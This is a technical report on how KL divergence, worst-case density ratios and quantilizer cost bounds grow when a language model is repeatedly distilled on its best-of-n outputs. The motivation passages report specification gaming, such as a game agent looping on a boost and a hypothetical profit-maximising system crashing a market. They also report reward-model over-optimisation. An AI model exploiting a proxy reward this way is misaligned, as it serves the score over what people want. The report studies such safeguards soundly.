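# How KL divergence and quantilizer cost bounds accumulate over repeated best-of-n distillation

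## What are best-of-n distillation and quantilizers, and why repeat the selection?

Best-of-n distillation trains a language model on its own best outputs. A developer draws n outputs from the model for the same prompt, scores each with an automatic measure of quality, and keeps the top scorer. The developer then trains the model until a single output is about as good as that top scorer, and can repeat the process with the improved model. Each repetition pushes the model further towards whatever the score rewards, which may differ from what people want. A quantilizer is a decision rule from AI safety research that also favours high-scoring options, but with a fixed limit on how far it departs from some source of ordinary behaviour. That limit provides a guarantee about harms that the score leaves out. Best-of-n selection is similar enough to a quantilizer to have the same form of guarantee.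 Repeating the selection weakens the guarantee, and this report examines how fast.

### Outputs, scores and selection

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the complete output. For each prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs, and training shifts probability from some outputs to others. The base model, meaning the model before the first selection, is the fixed reference point for measuring how far later models have moved.

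A developer needs a score to choose between outputs. It usually comes from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats their scores as estimates of human preferences. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives unit tests for code the same role, and warns that both kinds of scorer are inexact or incomplete. The score is called a proxy reward because it is used in place of what people want, and it can differ from what they want.

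On its own, best-of-n draws n independent outputs from one model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) classifies it as a sampling technique and mentions that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related methods to apply extra computation to an answer.

### A model with four outputs

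Suppose a base model has four possible outputs to a prompt, A, B, C and D, each with probability 1/4, and the proxy reward ranks them from A (lowest) to D (highest). Best-of-2 returns D whenever at least one of the two draws is D, which happens with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. It returns A only when both draws are A, which happens with probability 1/16. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 3/16 for B and 5/16 for C.

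| Output | Base probability | Quantile u | Best-of-2 probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/16 | 0.25 | 1/16 | 0.25 |
| B | 4/16 | 0.50 | 3/16 | 0.75 |
| C | 4/16 | 0.75 | 5/16 | 1.25 |
| D | 4/16 | 1.00 | 7/16 | 1.75 |

The quantile u of an output is the share of base-model outputs that score no higher than it does. The density ratio is the output's probability under the current model (here, the best-of-2 distribution) divided by its probability under the base model. A ratio above 1 means selection has made the output more common.

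KL divergence condenses the last column into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, with the average running over the current model's outputs:

KL = (1/16) ln 0.25 + (3/16) ln 0.75 + (5/16) ln 1.25 + (7/16) ln 1.75 ≈ 0.174

All logarithms are natural. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. (For a model with very many outputs, each of them improbable, best-of-n selection gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.193 for n = 2.) The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, in this case ln 1.75, or about 0.56.

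Best-of-n depends only on how the outputs rank, so the table would be the same whether D's score were slightly higher than C's or a hundred times higher. In *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper on best-of-n distillation, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) conjecture that this makes selection harder to exploit than direct maximisation of the reward. Using only ranks may help against a few absurdly large scores, but it doesn't help when an output ranks first by mistake.

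### The loop, and why developers run it

With training added, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer draws n outputs from the current model for each prompt in a training set.
2. The reward model scores every output.
3. For each prompt the developer keeps the highest scorer and discards the others.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the winners, so that a single sample from it comes to follow the distribution of the selected output. This step is the distillation.
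5. The new model replaces the old one, and sampling starts again.

A round is one selection followed by one distillation, and k is the number of rounds. The anchor is the model that supplies the candidates. In the plain loop, the developer replaces the anchor after every round, but they can also keep it fixed at the base model or change it slowly.

Practitioners often call steps 1 to 4 rejection sampling. Lambert describes it as among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. He says successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, but nobody has released clear details of the fine-tuning. "Keep the best" can also mean two things. In his example, with five prompts and four outputs each, a developer can keep the best output for each prompt or the best five of all twenty. Choosing from all twenty keeps two outputs from the third prompt and none from the fifth,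 so it changes which prompts the model trains on as well as how it answers them. Only choosing prompt by prompt is strictly best-of-n, and the best-of-n formulas assume it.

Two other published systems also train on outputs selected by a score, though neither follows the exact loop above. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) applies best-of-n to written chains of reasoning in a recommender system. A separate teacher model writes the candidates, the score is how much a chain helps to predict the right item, and the system discards a winner that does not help at all. *EvolveSearch* (2025) alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on outputs whose reward clears a threshold, and each fine-tuned model is the starting point for the next stage.

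Distillation reduces the computation needed for each answer. Best-of-n generates n outputs per answer, which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, identify as its significant practical drawback, while a distilled model generates only one. Dai and Du describe this as moving the computation from use into training. They also note that a distilled model must be retrained to use a new score, while a system that still searches at the time of use can switch without retraining.

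A single round can make the model only as good as best-of-n from the base model. A developer who wants more improvement could choose a larger n, but Sessa and colleagues give several reasons to prefer a small n and more rounds. The right n is hard to know beforehand, because a small one limits improvement and a very large one eventually over-optimises the reward model. Drawing each example from a best-of-n distribution takes n samples, which becomes impractical as n grows. Errors in estimated quantiles also have a larger effect at large n, because the weight that best-of-n gives an output contains the factor u^(n−1), where u is the output's quantile. If the true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the error inflates this factor by about 6 per cent for n = 2 and about thirtyfold for n = 64.

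However, small rounds add up to strong selection. Sessa and colleagues built their method on the observation that best-of-n from a best-of-n distribution matches best-of-n² from the original. If that holds exactly, ten rounds of best-of-2 equal a single best-of-1,024 from the base model. The equivalent n is the number N for which one best-of-N from the base model reproduces the current model's distribution. Repeated selection therefore still carries the hazard of a large n, but the hazard grows gradually, which gives the developer a chance to stop.

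### Quantilizers

How much harm strong selection can do depends on what the proxy reward omits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects well-known cases. A program playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners circled to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race, and simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was concerned with a more dangerous version of this problem when she proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring option, would cause a crash if doing so made the most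 money.

Taylor's remedy was to pick at random among good actions instead of taking the best one. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from what it has kept. Each action above the cut has its base probability divided by q, and each action below it has probability zero. In the four-output example, a 0.5-quantilizer returns C or D with probability 1/2 each. If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action receives whatever probability remains. With q = 0.4, for example, D has probability 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and C has the other 0.375. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

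A q-quantilizer limits harm because it makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let the cost of an output be any non-negative harm that the proxy reward does not measure. For any such cost function, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, a guarantee called a cost bound. MIRI quotes the figures from Taylor's paper, which are at most 10 times the base cost for the top 10 per cent and 100 times for the top 1 per cent. In the example, suppose D has a cost of 8 and the other options have none. The base model's expected cost is 2, best-of-2 raises it to 3.5, and the 0.5-quantilizer raises it to 4, the most that its bound allows.

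The protection a quantilizer's bound gives depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour causes some disaster once in 10,000 outputs, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause it once in 100. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where a system acts many times. Two choices, each from the top eighth, can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Repeated distillation differs from this because the model still gives one output per prompt, but samples it from a distribution that earlier rounds have already shifted toward high-scoring outputs.

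The guarantee also depends on costs being non-negative. Carey proves that quantilizers lose it when the unmeasured part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. In his experiments on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, quantilizers beat a system that optimised the score outright. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in a hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. In the pinball task, the only one where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

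### A hard cut and a smooth preference

Best-of-n and the quantilizer both favour outputs at high quantiles of the base distribution, but only the quantilizer has a hard cut-off. For a model with very many outputs, each of them improbable, Sessa and colleagues' formula for the best-of-n distribution gives a density ratio of n·u^(n−1) for an output at quantile u. This ratio rises smoothly from zero at the lowest quantile to n at the highest. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has a ratio of exactly n across the top fraction q of the base distribution and zero below it.

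Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer, and so the same tenfold cost bound. The winner of a best-of-10 draw comes from outside the top tenth with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer always picks from the top tenth. The average quantile is about 0.91 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer therefore selects more effectively under a given cap, which fits Taylor's result that no other rule with the same cost bound does better on the score. Best-of-n is much easier to run because it doesn't need an estimate of where the top tenth begins.

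### Distance and worst-case cost

Two quantities describe how a model changes over k rounds. The first is its KL divergence from the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) treats this divergence as a tradeoff against reward, because a larger n raises both. The second is the largest density ratio, which sets the worst-case multiple in the cost bound.

The KL divergence can never exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio, but it can be much smaller. Suppose imperfect training raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and shrinks all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is then only about 0.08, less than half of what best-of-2 produced with four outputs. If all the harm lies in that one output, though, the expected cost has grown 10,000-fold. Misplaced probability is the probability that distillation puts on a set of outputs beyond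 what exact selection would give that set. It can greatly increase the expected cost even when the KL divergence is small.

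## How far does one selection move the model?

The KL divergence given earlier for best-of-n selection, ln n − (n − 1)/n, applies to a base model with very many outputs, each of them improbable. For language models in general, the formula is an upper bound, and for some prompts a very loose one. Researchers treated it as exact for several years.

### The highest of n quantiles

The quantile u of a single output drawn from the base model is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because by definition a tenth of such draws fall below 0.1, half fall below 0.5, and so on. Best-of-n draws n independent outputs and keeps the one with the highest quantile. The highest quantile is at most t only if all n quantiles are, which happens with probability t^n. Differentiating t^n gives the density of the highest quantile, n·u^(n−1).

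A single base draw has density 1 on the same interval, so the density ratio at quantile u is also n·u^(n−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* places best-of-n in a wider family of methods that multiply the base distribution by a non-decreasing function of the reward.

Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives the KL divergence:

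KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

The remaining integral is the average logarithm of the winner's quantile. Its integrand is the derivative of u^n · ln u − u^n/n, which goes from 0 at u = 0 to −1/n at u = 1. The integral therefore equals −1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this gives 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636, and for n = 16 it gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. The first term, ln n, is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which occurs only at the top quantile. The second term is subtracted because most winners fall somewhat short of the top. It approaches 1 as n grows, so for large n the KL divergence is about ln n − 1.

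### Why the formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier works that give the formula as an equality. The six include *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) and *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao. The derivation in that post relies on the unstated assumption that every output is improbable.

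In Beirami and colleagues' example of what happens otherwise, a model has only two outputs, each with probability 1/2, and the reward model scores the second higher. Best-of-n returns the first output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the second output's probability approaches 1, double its original value, and the KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.693. The divergence can't exceed that limit, but the formula keeps growing with n.

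The next table compares the formula with exact values for that model and for the four-output model used earlier.

| n | Formula | Four equally likely outputs | Two equally likely outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.174 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.590 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.330 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 1.386 | 0.693 |

The formula can never be too low, because it ignores the averaging of density ratios within each output, and that averaging can't raise the KL divergence. Each output occupies a block of quantiles as wide as its base probability. D, the top output of the four, occupies the block from 0.75 to 1. If many improbable outputs filled that block instead, best-of-2 would favour the higher ones, with density ratios rising from 1.5 to 2. Because D is a single output, the whole block gets the average ratio of 1.75.

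Beirami and colleagues turn this into a proof. An output whose block runs from a to b has best-of-n probability b^n − a^n and contributes (b^n − a^n) · ln[(b^n − a^n)/(b − a)] to the KL divergence. This contribution is at most the integral of n·v^(n−1) · ln(n·v^(n−1)) from a to b. The difference is the output's best-of-n probability times another KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. It measures how unevenly selection would have spread probability inside the block. Summing the bounds over all blocks gives the integral from 0 to 1, which is the formula. The bound holds for every prompt, so it also holds for an average over prompts.

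Mroueh (2024) proves the same bound differently in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. The proof starts with n continuous random numbers and their maximum, then converts numbers into scores and scores into outputs. Applying the same conversion to samples from two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them (the data processing inequality). If the conversion is one-to-one, the divergence stays the same and the bound is exact. This requires infinitely many outputs, no ties, and scores whose cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. A real model has finitely many outputs, so the conversion maps a whole range of numbers to each one, which loses information and can only lower the divergence.

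Mroueh's version also covers reward models that give different outputs the same score, whereas Beirami and colleagues assume every score is unique. Mroueh's version requires that the same random rule can turn a score back into an output for both the base model and the best-of-n distribution. Picking at random among tied winners satisfies this condition because each tied winner is still an ordinary base draw with that score.

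The correction means that studies that plotted reward against the formula overstated how far selection had moved the model, so the true trade-off for best-of-n is at least as good as they reported. More recent theoretical work has adopted the inequality. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) cites Beirami and colleagues for an upper bound of ln n.

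Both the formula and its correction assume that the reward model compares whole outputs. In a variant called blockwise best-of-n, a program draws n short continuations, keeps the best one and continues from it. Beirami and colleagues prove that the bound for this variant is the formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. For ten blocks of best-of-4, the bound is 6.36, higher than the 5.93 for best-of-1,024 on whole outputs.

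### When the formula is accurate and when it fails

How much the formula overstates the divergence depends on how often the n draws repeat one another. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a base probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-16, this bound is less than 0.0005 when δ is one in a million. When δ is 0.01, the bound is 4.8, which is uninformative because the overstatement can't exceed the formula's value of 1.835.

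They derive this from a sharper bound in which the sum of the squared output probabilities replaces δ. That sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same output, and n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the sharper bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs.

Long answers usually satisfy the condition easily. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about 10^−30, so duplicates are extremely rare for any practical n. Short factual answers may not satisfy it, because a model can give the same one most of the time. The condition also gets harder to meet as n rises, and repeated rounds raise the equivalent n quickly.

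At the other extreme, n is large enough that the draws almost always include the top-scoring output, so best-of-n returns it nearly every time. If that output has probability ε under the base model, its density ratio approaches 1/ε and the KL divergence levels off at ln(1/ε). For the four-output model, this limit is ln 4, or 1.386. The formula keeps growing with n, and Beirami and colleagues show that its error eventually grows at least as fast as ln(nε).

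They also give an upper bound that follows this levelling-off. It treats the top output exactly and applies the continuous formula to all the others:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [ln n + (n − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · ln{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}

The factor (1 − ε)^n is the chance that all n draws miss the top output. The bound is close to the original formula when this chance is near 1 and close to ln(1/ε) when it is near 0.

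The divergence can also level off and then start rising again. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model has five outputs. The best has probability 1/10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. For n in the tens, selection mostly finds the best of the four common outputs, and the KL divergence stays near ln 4, or about 1.4. As n approaches 10,000, the rare output starts to appear in the draws, and the divergence climbs towards ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If the rare output ranks first because of an error in the reward model, a developer who saw the divergence flatten at 1.4 would have little warning that a larger n would select it.

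### Estimating the divergence from samples

A developer rarely knows the base probability of the top-scoring output, because the n draws may not include it. But they can compute the base probability of the output that best-of-n returned. Beirami and colleagues propose substituting that probability for ε in d and averaging the result over many selections.

In the two-output model with n = 4, both outputs have probability 1/2, so the estimate is 0.499 whichever output wins. The true divergence is 0.459, and the formula gives 0.636. For each individual selection, the estimate lies between zero and the formula's value.

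Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of the proposed estimate is never below the true KL divergence. They report that tens of thousands of randomly generated cases agree, but nobody has proved it. They do prove that the average of a simpler estimate, ln{[1 − (1 − p)^n]/p}, is an upper bound, where p is the base probability of the returned output. This bound is too high by (n − 1)/n when outputs are improbable, which is where the original formula works well. A developer who needs a guarantee can use the original formula or the simpler estimate's true average, whichever is lower. A finite set of selections only approximates that average. For both estimates, the sampling error can be large when a rare output is chosen in some selections and not others.

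Beirami and colleagues also tried the estimate on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using four prompts that they describe as cherry-picked. For prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the original formula was already loose at n of about 20, while the new estimate stayed close to the sharper bound d(ε). The reward in the first tests was the response's own log-probability under the model. This reward ranks the model's most probable answer first, so the divergence levels off early and the formula is especially loose. The pattern was similar when they rewarded short responses instead. These tests show that the formula can be loose for a real model, but four chosen prompts are not enough to tell how often this happens.

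### Other measures of the same move

The effect of selection can also be measured by the win rate, which is the probability that a selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting as half. If there are no ties, the n candidates and the fresh draw are equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the win rate, which makes n/(n + 1) an upper bound. In the two-output model, the win rate never exceeds 0.75.

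The win rate rises slowly once n is large. Increasing n from 16 to 64 raises it from 0.941 to 0.985, while the value of the KL formula rises from 1.835 to 3.175. The win rate also measures wins by reward-model score, so a high win rate is not evidence that people would prefer the selected outputs.

Rényi divergences form a family of measures with an adjustable order α, and higher orders give more weight to outputs with large density ratios. The divergence of order α is 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of the base model's average of the density ratio raised to the power α. For best-of-n in the continuous case, that average is the integral of n^α · u^(α(n−1)), which equals n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1). The result is Mroueh's formula:

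Rényi divergence of order α = 1/(α − 1) · ln[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]

As with the KL divergence, he proves that this is an upper bound for models with finitely many outputs. The bound approaches the KL formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, as α approaches 1, and ln n as α increases without limit. For n = 4, it rises from 0.636 at order 1 to 0.827 at order 2 and 1.159 at order 10, with a limit of 1.386.

That limit is the max-divergence, which also follows from the block picture. The density ratio of any output is the average of n·v^(n−1) over its block, which is at most n because v is never above 1. The top-scoring output has the largest ratio, [1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε, which is below both n and 1/ε whenever n is at least 2 and ε is less than 1.

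### One quantilizer step

The KL divergence of a q-quantilizer is ln(1/q), because every output it can return has a density ratio of 1/q. Since this ratio is the same for all of those outputs, the max-divergence and every Rényi divergence of positive order also equal ln(1/q).

The KL divergence is exactly ln(1/q) when the cut falls between two outputs, and lower when the cut splits an output. In the earlier example with q = 0.4, it is 0.725, while ln(1/0.4) is 0.916. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the quantilizer in a way that handles such cases without arbitrary tie-breaking. The definition sets the cut at the lowest score that base draws exceed with probability at most q.

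Beirami and colleagues analyse the same distribution under the name "rewind-and-repeat", though they don't connect it to quantilizers. The method draws from the base model until an output's score reaches a fixed threshold, then returns that output. If a base draw passes with probability w, the result is a w-quantilizer with no split output. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/w), and it needs 1/w draws on average. OpenAI had noted in 2022 that taking the first sample that falls in a chosen subset gives a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the subset's probability.

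A developer can estimate this divergence by counting draws, without computing any output probabilities. If the program accepts draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimate averages exactly ln(1/w).

Best-of-n and a quantilizer with q = 1/n have the same cap on the density ratio. They also need the same number of draws on average if the quantilizer uses rewind-and-repeat. The next table compares them in the continuous case.

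| Measure | Best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 16 | Quantilizer with q = 1/n | q = 1/4 | q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.636 | 1.835 | ln n | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | ln[n²/(2n − 1)] | 0.827 | 2.111 | ln n | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| Max-divergence | ln n | 1.386 | 2.773 | ln n | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| Win rate | n/(n + 1) | 0.800 | 0.941 | 1 − 1/(2n) | 0.875 | 0.969 |

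The quantilizer has a higher win rate here, but its KL divergence is also higher, by (n − 1)/n. Which rule looks better therefore depends on what the developer holds fixed. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 and a win rate of 0.909. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence keeps the top 24.6 per cent of outputs and has a win rate of 0.877.

Beirami and colleagues find the same ordering in numerical examples. Best-of-n came close to the highest win rate possible for each level of KL divergence, and rewind-and-repeat did worse. Best-of-n did well because it approximates the distribution with the highest expected reward for a given KL divergence, which is the base distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for a single draw with continuous scores, the match is exact only when the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of ln u.

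At the same KL divergence, however, the quantilizer's largest probability ratio is smaller than best-of-n's. At a KL divergence of 1.40, the quantilizer makes no output more than 4.1 times as likely as under the base model, whereas best-of-10 makes some nearly 10 times as likely. Two rules with the same KL divergence can therefore have very different cost bounds.

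## Do k rounds of best-of-n equal one best-of-n^k?

If distillation is exact and the reward model ranks the outputs in the same order every round, k rounds of best-of-n produce the same model as one round of best-of-N, where N = n^k. For example, three rounds of best-of-2 equal one round of best-of-8. Sessa and colleagues base their repeated method on this identity, but they define their notation only informally and don't write out a proof. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity as one step in a longer argument about what the loop converges to.

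### The proof

Let F(t) be the probability that a single output from the current model has a proxy reward of at most t. The winner of a best-of-n draw scores at most t exactly when all n candidates do, which happens with probability F(t)^n. After exact distillation, a single output from the new model has the same distribution as the winner, so one round turns F into F^n.

The second round turns F^n into (F^n)^n = F^(n²). Each further round multiplies the exponent by n, so k rounds give F^(n^k). A single round of best-of-n^k from the base model gives the same function. An output at quantile u of the base model is therefore at quantile u^(n^k) after k rounds. For example, with best-of-2, the base model's median output is at quantile 0.25 after one round and 0.0625 after two.

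The rounds don't have to be the same size. Rounds of best-of-2, best-of-3 and best-of-5, in any order, give N = 30. Selection at the time of use also multiplies N. Five rounds of best-of-4, followed by choosing the best of eight outputs from the final model, give best-of-8,192 from the base model. Dai and Du describe training a model specifically to supply candidates for a fixed best-of-N at the time of use. That model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, so its own distribution need not be a best-of-N of the base model, and the multiplication rule doesn't apply.

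The proof needs each of its conditions. If the base model stays the anchor, every round starts from the original F and N never rises above n. If training is inexact, the next round starts from something other than F^n. If the developer changes the reward model between rounds, F no longer refers to a single ranking.

### Discrete outputs and ties

The n^k identity is exact even when the n draws include repeats, unlike the usual KL formula, because the identity's proof doesn't assume that each output is improbable. For a model with finitely many outputs, F rises in steps, and the height of each step is the total probability of the outputs with that score. If an output occupies the quantiles from a to b, its best-of-n probability is b^n − a^n, the expression Beirami and colleagues use. After k rounds, its probability is b^(n^k) − a^(n^k).

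Sessa and colleagues write the same probability as the output's base probability, b − a, times b^(N−1), times a correction for repeated draws, 1 + a/b + … + (a/b)^(N−1). The product is again b^N − a^N.

The next table applies two rounds of best-of-2 to the four-output model.

| Output | Base model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64/256 | 16/256 | 1/256 |
| B | 64/256 | 48/256 | 15/256 |
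| C | 64/256 | 80/256 | 65/256 |
| D | 64/256 | 112/256 | 175/256 |

A single best-of-4 from the base model returns D if at least one of the four draws is D. This happens with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴ = 175/256, the same as for two rounds of best-of-2.

If two outputs have the same score, the developer needs a rule for choosing between them. If C and D tie, for example, the rule could be to always rank D first. Every output then has its own rank, and the numbers in the table don't change. Sessa and colleagues note that any strict order will do, but the developer has to use the same one in every round. If the first round favours D and the second favours C, C ends up with probability 135/256 and D with 105/256, which doesn't match a single best-of-4 under either order.

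The other option is to choose at random among the tied candidates. F still determines the total probability of C and D, which is 240/256 after two rounds. The tied candidates are ordinary draws from the current model, so selection leaves the ratio of C to D unchanged. A single best-of-4 also leaves it unchanged, and both procedures give C and D a probability of 120/256 each. Keeping whichever tied output came first has the same effect, because the draws are independent and in no particular order.

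The limit as k grows depends on the tie-breaking rule. The fixed order leads to a model that always returns D, while random choice leads to one that returns C and D equally often. Yang and colleagues derive the second kind of limit, which is the base model restricted to its top-scoring outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This limit is a quantilizer whose q is the base probability of the top score. Their proof uses the density formula for continuous scores, which gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1 for two equally likely outputs with n = 2. These add up to more than 1, but the exact formula with random tie-breaking leads to the same limit.

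Ties are common when outputs are scored pass or fail, as with unit tests for code. If 10 per cent of base outputs pass, five rounds of best-of-2 raise the pass rate to 1 − 0.9³², or 96.6 per cent. With random tie-breaking, further rounds can never make a passing output more than ten times as likely as under the base model.

### A knockout tournament

The identity can be pictured as a knockout tournament in which n^k outputs from the base model compete in matches of n, and only the top scorer in each match advances. After k levels, one output is left. For n = 4 and k = 5, there are 1,024 entrants and 341 matches. If the scoring is consistent, the best entrant can't lose a match, so the champion is the best of all n^k. A sample from the model after j rounds has the same distribution as the winner of a tournament with n^j entrants. Distillation replaces the lower levels of the tournament with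 a model that produces their winners directly.

Consistent scoring means that every comparison follows the same ranking. A scorer that compares outputs in pairs might rank A above B, B above C and C above A. There is then no best output, and the winner depends on how the outputs are paired.

Researchers on genetic algorithms derived the same mathematics for populations of candidate solutions, in which fitter members leave more copies in the next generation. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, show that one common scheme squares the share of the population below any given fitness level each generation, which is the n = 2 case of the identity. They also show that this scheme performs identically, in expectation, to tournaments between two members. Their equations describe expected shares, and a simulated population of 256 stayed very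 close to those shares. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, use order statistics, the theory of ranked samples, to predict how strongly tournaments of other sizes select for fitness.

### What the rounds save and what training must supply

A developer draws n·k outputs per prompt over k rounds of best-of-n, compared with n^k for a single selection of the same strength. The table gives four ways to reach best-of-1,024.

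| n | Rounds | Draws per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 32 | 2 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

Reaching a target N takes n·ln N/ln n draws in total. Best-of-2 and best-of-4 need the same number of draws, but best-of-4 needs half as many rounds of training. Best-of-3 needs about 5 per cent fewer draws than either.

Five rounds of best-of-4 use only 20 draws per prompt, so they can match best-of-1,024 only if training raises the probability of good outputs that were never drawn for that prompt. The winner of a best-of-1,024 draw has an average quantile of about 0.999, and the four base-model draws in the first round have only a 0.4 per cent chance of including an output above that level. Training can make up the difference only if the model learns from many prompts what high-scoring outputs have in common. If the model merely memorised the winner for each prompt, the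 second round would draw four copies of it, and the loop would never improve on best-of-4.

The count of 20 also assumes one winner per prompt per round, but distillation needs many winners. J-BOND, the practical version of Sessa and colleagues' method, uses n = 2 and draws three outputs for each prompt in a training step, two from the anchor and one from the model in training. In one variant, the anchor changes every 50 steps and each step uses 128 prompts, so a single round takes 19,200 outputs. Yang and colleagues say repeated best-of-n distillation takes too much computation to be practical, and they propose a less demanding method that approximates its limit. Repeated distillation still needs far fewer outputs than drawing n^k for every training example, but the amount of computation remains large.

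### When the scorer makes mistakes

A scorer may give different verdicts on the same two answers, as when a language model is asked which is better and random sampling changes its reply. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) study knockout tournaments with this kind of scorer in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*. Their method generates candidate solutions, pairs them at random, compares each pair several times and advances the majority winner to the next round. They don't train on the winners, but exact distillation would give the same equation relating one round to the next.

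Suppose the current model produces the better of two outputs with probability p, and the scorer picks the better one from a mixed pair with probability c. Best-of-2 returns the better output if both candidates are that output, or if the pair is mixed and the scorer gets it right. The new probability is

p² + 2p(1 − p)·c = p + (2c − 1)(p − p²).

Chen and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a lower bound when the scorer's accuracy is at least c on every mixed pair.

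The next table shows, for three scorers, the probability of the better of two outputs after each round of best-of-2. The two outputs are equally likely at the start. The first scorer is always right. The second is right 75 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent across comparisons. The third ranks the outputs correctly for 75 per cent of prompts and wrongly for the rest, and it makes the same mistakes every round. Its column is an average over prompts.

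| Rounds | No errors | Fresh errors | Same errors every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 0.742 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.838 | 0.748 |

With fresh errors, it takes nine rounds to reach the 0.996 that an accurate scorer reaches in three. A scorer that is right 75 per cent of the time is equivalent to one that is perfect half the time and tosses a coin the other half. A coin toss between two candidates just returns an ordinary draw from the current model. Each round therefore turns F into ½F + ½F², and after two rounds the result is

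¼F + ⅜F² + ¼F³ + ⅛F⁴.

A quarter of outputs have in effect gone through no selection, and only an eighth have gone through the full best-of-4. In general, no single best-of-N from the base model gives this mixture, so the identity fails. Selection also slows down. Once the worse output is rare, each round only about halves its probability, whereas a round with an accurate scorer would square it.

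Repeating each comparison reduces errors that are independent between comparisons. Taking the majority of three comparisons raises accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent, and the better output's probability becomes 0.672, 0.823 and 0.923 after one, two and three rounds. Repetition helps only if the scorer does better than chance on that pair. If its accuracy is 40 per cent, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires better-than-chance accuracy on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, a condition they call somewhat restricted and non-robust.

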